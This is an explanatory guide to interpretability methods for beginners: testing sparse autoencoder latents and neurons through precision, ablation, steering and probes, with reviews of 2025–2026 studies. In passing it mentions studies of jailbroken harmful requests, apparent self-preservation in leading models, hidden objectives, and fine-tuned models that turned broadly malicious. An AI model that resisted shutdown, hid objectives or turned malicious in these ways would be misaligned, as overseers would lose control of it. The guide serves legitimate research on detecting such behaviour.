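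Labeling a random sample of 200 activations is enough for a rough estimate of precision. Recall is harder to estimate because only 0.4% of the tokens in this example are about beekeeping, so a random sample would contain very few of them. A keyword search is quick and works well for things like dates or snippets of code, but it misses passages that discuss a topic in other words. A language model can find those, though the learner should check some of its answers. The learner should also decide in advance whether to count tokens or whole passages, because a latent that fires once per sentence about bees would have poor recall by token but excellent recall by sentence.

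Tian and colleagues generated texts instead of searching for rare ones. They gave a language model 15 examples that activated a latent, asked it for ten similar texts and counted how many of these also activated the latent. Among 1,347 latents that had scored well on an automated test of interpretability, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. People rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from the real examples. The rate was nearly the same for texts that did activate the latent, so poor imitations don't seem to explain the failures.

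Most of the latents in this test therefore did well. But Tian and colleagues had excluded latents that were rare or needed more context, which left only 2,061 of the 10,000 they sampled. The method also measures recall only on texts like its starting examples, and it doesn't measure precision.

### Changing the latent and trying something simpler

A latent can detect a topic without having much effect on what the model writes. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL by checking which texts activated the neurons and by intervening on them. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect. The study tested neurons, not SAE latents, but the same two checks apply to latents.

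The learner can set the latent to zero on a prompt where it fires and check whether the model's predictions change. In the invented example, the word "honey" might become less likely after a sentence about opening a hive. Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction also changes the output, because the reconstruction is imperfect. SAELens has an option to add the reconstruction error back, so that only the edit to the latent has an effect. With this option on, setting a latent to zero when it isn't firing should change nothing, which is a useful test of the code.

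Hussein and colleagues describe steering as increasing a latent's activation, decoding the result and putting it back into the model. Neuronpedia lets users do this without code, and the results are often easier to see than those of switching a latent off. But the user has to choose a strength, and a very high one can break the model. Steering also shows what the latent's direction can do, but not whether the model normally uses it that way. Switching the latent off tests that better, though a small effect may only mean that other latents carry the same information.

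Finally, the learner should try an easier method. To find texts about beekeeping, they could ask a language model or train a linear probe on the labels they have already collected. The probe needs separate test data, and Nanda suggests also training one on shuffled labels to check that it can't predict them. To make the model talk about bees, they could just ask it to. Nanda thinks anyone who wants others to use a steering method should show that it works better than changing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation.

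### Two projects that used a feature browser

One team won an Apart Research hackathon with a project on how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an" before it has written the next word. Before using Neuroscope, they looked for a prompt on which the model was confident, and had to move from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Large to find one. The prompt had a sentence about picking a pear from a pear tree, followed by an unfinished sentence about climbing an apple tree and picking something. The model gave " an" a 64% probability of coming next. Changing "apple" to "lemon" made it predict " a" instead.

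The team then copied activations from the apple run into the lemon run. Restoring one neuron, number 892 in layer 31, recovered half of the difference between the two words, about as much as restoring its whole MLP layer. They looked the neuron up in Neuroscope only after this, and its top examples were all tokens that came just before " an".

After looking at 20 examples, they ran the model on about 10 million tokens and found that the more strongly the neuron fired, the more often the model predicted " an". When they tried the same thing with a neuron that seemed to predict " though", the results were much messier because the neuron also predicted " however", as they saw in Neuroscope. The browser helped them confirm one guess and correct another, but most of the evidence came from experiments on the model.

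A more recent example is a study whose first author, Claire Tian, was at a secondary school. The team used Neuronpedia's data service for early exploration, then tested existing SAEs and presented the work at a workshop of NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. Tian did the first exploration and built the main evaluation, but Nathan Hu of Stanford proposed the question and led the writing. The project shows how far people can get without training an SAE, but it doesn't show that most beginners could do this alone.

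### Moving on to attribution graphs

After studying a single latent, a learner can try Nanda's starter project with attribution graphs on Gemma 2B. The question about "a" and "an" would work well for this. The learner first has to check that Gemma predicts "an" on the original prompt, since GPT-2 Small did not. Suppose the graph then suggests that Gemma predicts "an" because it has computed that "apple" is likely to follow. The learner could replace the apple tree with an orange tree and then a lemon tree. If the article depends on the fruit, Gemma should keep "an" for the orange and switch to "a" for the lemon. If it switches for both, the explanation may be specific to apples. The learner should also read the examples for the important latents in the graph, because their labels can be wrong in the ways described above.

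Nanda expects people to be confused for much of a project like this. He suggests that anyone who is stuck set a timer for five minutes and list possible explanations or things to try, while assuming that the true explanation is probably one they haven't thought of. His two-hour limit applies to each approach, and after two or three dead ends it is fine to pick another problem. He warns against switching so often that people never learn to get unstuck. At the end of each small project, he recommends spending at least an hour reviewing what worked, what didn't and what to do differently next time.

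## How far to trust what an open SAE shows

A latent can have good precision and recall and still reveal little about the model. It may match a concept the model uses, but it may also be an artifact of SAE training, or respond to a word that often appears alongside the concept. It may also be less useful than a simpler tool, a problem Nanda's team ran into in 2025, before he wrote his guide.

### Detecting harmful intent

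Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, looked for a practical task that SAEs could do about as well as existing methods. Nobody has a list of a model's true features to check an SAE against, so they reasoned that a good SAE should at least help with a task people already care about. They chose detecting harmful intent in user requests that used jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safety training. They trained detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on new ones.

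They compared two kinds of detector:

linear probe: score = w · x + c

sparse SAE probe: score = v · f_S + c

Here x is the model's activation, f_S is a small selection of the SAE's latents, and training sets the weights w and v and the constant c. A linear probe can use every number in the activation, so it may learn accidental patterns, such as a phrase that appears only in the harmful training examples. The team expected the SAE probe to avoid more of these patterns because it could use only a few latents, each of which should represent one concept.

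The linear probes did better than the SAE probes, by what Nanda called a major gap. They also did surprisingly well in absolute terms for a task that seems complicated. The team could not tell why the SAE probes did worse. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the linear probe found a useful mixture of many concepts. Or the model may have such a concept and the SAE failed to learn it.

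SAEs did help in one way, because the sparse probes let the team quickly spot and clean up accidental patterns in the dataset. The cleaning may also have helped the linear probes, making it harder for the SAEs to outperform them. The team thought it could probably have found the patterns without SAEs, given more time. Still, a learner who already has an open SAE can check a dataset this way with little effort before training a probe on it.

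After this project, the team gave lower priority to research on understanding and improving SAEs. Nanda said the experiment alone would not have changed his mind as much. Other groups had got negative results using SAEs to steer models and remove knowledge from them, and most of the successes came from niche or contrived tasks. SAEs also had known flaws, such as absorption, in which other latents take over part of a concept that one latent should represent. The team wrote that even on Neuronpedia, the latents that fire on an arbitrary sentence don't perfectly match a clear explanation.

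Sam Marks, who had worked on *Sparse Feature Circuits*, thought the experiment was weaker evidence about SAEs than the team believed. Even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that work better on new data, because relying on only a few concepts may not help a probe generalize. The training process had also chosen the latents automatically, and Marks thought a fairer test would have people read the latents and decide which ones the probe may use.

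*Sparse Feature Circuits* describes a classifier that read people's biographies and had come to rely on gender. The researchers removed the latents that seemed related to gender, without using any labelled examples of gender. Deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too. Marks, one of the researchers, accepted that the task was therefore easier than he had thought, but still believed interpretability could solve harder versions of it.

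Nanda replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, so it counts against SAEs if linear probes can do it and SAEs can't. This seems right as advice about tools, since someone with labelled examples should try a linear probe first. Marks's objection matters more for a learner reading latents one by one, because the experiment did not test whether people can correctly work out what a latent responds to.

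### Tests of individual latents in 2026

A common way to find a latent for some behaviour is to run an SAE on texts with and without the behaviour and pick the latents whose activations differ most. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, checked whether this works for reasoning. They took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning text from other text, then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each latent into text with no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, 45% to 90% of the latents activated.

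For the remaining latents, a language model wrote texts that contained no reasoning but still activated the latent, and reworded real reasoning so that the latent stopped firing. No latent met all the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. The criteria were strict, and the researchers made it easier for a latent to fail by trying several ways of inserting words and counting only the strongest effect. But a latent that fires because someone has added "wait" to a recipe is not a reliable sign of reasoning.

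Ma and colleagues also give a simplified mathematical reason to expect this. They describe the activation during reasoning as

h = a v₁ + b g

where v₁ is the direction for a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and g is everything that varies between one piece of reasoning and another, spread over many other directions. They assume that the SAE already has a latent for every direction and that training penalises the sum of the activations, with strength λ. The best encoding then moves each latent λ/2 closer to zero, and any latent smaller than that becomes zero.

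Suppose a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.2. The latent for "wait" drops only from 1 to 0.9. If g is spread over 400 directions, its typical size in each is 0.05, below the cutoff of 0.1, so most of them disappear. The theorem in the paper implies that at most about 5% of the squared size of g survives, and at most 0.3% with 900 directions. Real SAEs are messier, and Gemma Scope penalises the number of active latents instead of the sum of their activations. A similar result in the paper holds for SAEs that keep only the largest activations.

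Anyone who downloads an SAE can run both of Ma and colleagues' tests by hand. If a latent seems to represent deception, for example, they can put its top words into an honest message, then rewrite a deceptive message without those words. The tests matter most for abstract labels, because a latent for Python code or French is less likely to depend on a few words that merely accompany the concept.

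The latents might also have come out differently in another training run. Ghosh and colleagues describe earlier work that helps explain the low match rates in their study. Lan and colleagues found that SAEs with different random starting points cover similar spaces overall, even though their individual latents differ. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction and fall into groups that do reappear. Two SAEs may therefore capture the same information but divide it into latents differently.

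So finding a latent for a concept in one SAE is weak evidence that the model represents that concept as a unit, and failing to find one is weak evidence that it doesn't. A learner can partly check a latent by comparing SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 that differ only in their random starting point. If both have a latent with nearly the same direction that fires on the same texts, the latent is less likely to be an accident of one training run.

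Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied whether the model needs the information in a latent. They used public SAEs and data from Neuronpedia. They chose latents that fire on a single word and its variants because it is easy to check what these respond to. Even so, only 64% of the Neuronpedia labels for such latents in GPT-2 Small contained the word.

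Cho and colleagues then set these latents to zero, one at a time. Across seven combinations of model and SAE family, this significantly lowered the model's logit for the word in 178 of 208 layers, but the effect was usually small. For latents that respond to ordinary nouns, the logit fell by 0.063 on average, which lowers the word's odds by about 6% if nothing else changes. Only 13% of these latents changed the logit by more than 0.1 in either direction. The effect was larger for number latents, with an average drop of 0.522, which lowers the odds by about 41%.

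The results also depended on the SAE. With Llama Scope, the word recovered to within twice its original rank 96% to 98% of the time, so a word ranked fifth would usually end up no lower than tenth. Cho and colleagues think the latents in these SAEs are locally redundant, so others can make up for a missing one. Gemma Scope's latents were harder to replace. Someone who sees a clear effect from deleting a latent in Gemma should repeat the test in Llama before assuming the same result there, and should report which SAE they used.

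### Why Nanda still recommends SAEs

Nanda calls small improvements to SAEs the tail end of a fad, yet he includes using SAEs among the essential skills for beginners. These views are compatible because a tool can be worth learning even if small improvements to it aren't worth researching. A new SAE design might reconstruct activations slightly better without changing what anyone can learn from them, and existing SAEs can still reveal something unexpected. His team acted on the same distinction when it released Gemma Scope 2 several months after lowering the priority of SAE research.

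Nanda thinks SAEs are most useful when people don't know what they are looking for. In the exchange with Marks, he said that most of their good applications were in discovery and generating hypotheses. *Position*, a 2026 conference paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues, uses the same distinction to explain the mixed evidence. It argues that SAEs may be worse than other methods for acting on known concepts but are especially good at finding unknown ones. The harmful-intent experiment fits this well. The team knew the concept in advance and had labelled examples, so it could train a probe directly, but the SAE helped it notice patterns nobody had thought to look for.

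Discovery can also be done without SAEs. Marks said that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs in an exercise where researchers tried to find a model's hidden objective. Another participant in the exchange doubted that SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that only look at a model's outputs, partly because SAEs have a large upfront cost. Using an open SAE avoids most of that cost, so the case for SAEs is stronger for a beginner who downloads one than for a team deciding whether to train a new suite.

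Nanda has also become more interested in simpler tools. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he called himself "a big convert to probes". In December 2025 he and seven colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that his team had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he described testing progress on measurable tasks with today's models. A researcher who takes this approach might use an SAE for an afternoon and drop it once a prompt or a probe answers the question.

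Nanda tells beginners not to worry about fads in their throwaway projects, because the aim is to practise. Someone who spends a week investigating a latent learns to design experiments and doubt their own explanations, even if nobody else cares about the latent. Once learners move on to longer projects they hope to publish, he tells them to avoid fads, compare their methods with serious alternatives and show that they haven't picked only their best examples.

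A project that used an SAE to find a surprising behaviour, then confirmed it by changing prompts or training a probe, would be stronger than a page of interesting latents because its conclusion wouldn't depend on the SAE. Learners may also find that they didn't need an SAE. Nanda supervised a study of apparent self-preservation in leading models. It began with simple tests of the models' behaviour, and those tests were enough.

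### The renewed case for neurons

In late 2026 several researchers argued that people had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped run a 2023 OpenAI project that found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He now estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job.

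A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In GPT-2, a neuron applies a nonlinear function to one weighted sum, but in many newer models it multiplies two:

activation = SiLU(gate) × up

The gate and up values are separate weighted sums of the numbers in the residual stream, and the SiLU function stays close to zero when the gate is strongly negative. The up value can be positive or negative, so a neuron can fire strongly in either direction and may respond to different things in each. A browser that shows only the highest activations misses what the neuron responds to in the negative direction.

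Cammarata describes the 90% figure as a preliminary estimate that depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job. He thinks many apparently unrelated jobs are natural extensions of an older one. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Others look unrelated because a tool checks only the words before an activation. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic seemed to fire on unrelated text too, but there it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

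Goodfire followed the essay with more systematic measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In these models, a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, by only 2.9%. The team also found that most neurons have either a single role or one that matters far more than the others.

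AI agents then wrote short descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is impressive, but random text is an easy comparison. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage, and only one passage in 100 activates the neuron. About 84% of the passages it picks out would then be wrong, because passages that don't activate the neuron are 99 times as common. The descriptions also passed a harder test. Using the description alone to predict the neuron's activation on each token undid 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. This test covered only strong activations, which are the easiest to describe.

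inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by a pseudonymous group, tested sparsity in 23 open models. They allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model needed per token. The share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. On Goodfire's own model, keeping the strongest 7.8% of expert neurons meant keeping about 18% of all active neurons, since Goodfire had left one always-on expert untouched. The group has not yet tested Cammarata's 90% estimate.

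*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. It describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires on prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two topics share the name "John", which the neuron adds in both cases. The neuron's machine-written description doesn't mention John.

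In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. This addresses only part of the old complaint about neurons, because a neuron can add one clear concept each time and still have a confusing set of top examples, as the "John" neuron does.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, then tried using neurons in practice. Neurons chosen by their examples and outputs generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. As in the DeepMind experiment, a trained classifier usually seems to be the better detector when labelled examples are available.

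### Choosing which units to browse

Beginners can still use SAEs, but they now have good reason to try neurons as well. Every transformer with MLP layers already has neurons, so there is nothing extra to train or download, and there is no reconstruction error. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and they built a method for tracing circuits directly through them.

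Neurons are especially convenient for studying what fine-tuning changed. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original and used the differences to help find hidden behaviours. One type of model they studied had become broadly malicious after narrow training. One of Nanda's suggested starter projects is about the same effect, and a learner could begin it with neurons even if nobody has released an SAE for the model.

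SAEs are still easier for exploring a single prompt. By inneratom-ai's measure, the smallest Gemma 3 model needs an average of almost 800 neurons in each of its 18 layers per token, while Google DeepMind's recommended SAEs have 30 to 60 active latents. The counts aren't directly comparable, because an SAE loses some information, but the shorter list is much easier to read. Neurons also show only what the MLP layers compute. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models probably do compress features into overlapping directions in the residual stream, where there is more need to save space. If so, finding out what the residual stream contains will still take an SAE or a probe, even if neurons are as clean as Cammarata thinks.

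An open SAE is therefore still a sensible default for a first project on Gemma 2 2B. After studying a latent, the learner could look for neurons in earlier layers that write something similar into the residual stream, and read their strongest positive and negative examples. Neuroscope covers only small, older models, but Goodfire published a neuron atlas alongside its 2026 study.

Beginners also shouldn't choose a unit because they expect the field to settle on it. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's team, which long aimed to break models down into interpretable components, now gives more priority to work that can help with safety within about 18 months. The tests a learner practises on a latent, such as measuring precision, rewording texts and switching the unit off, also work on neurons.
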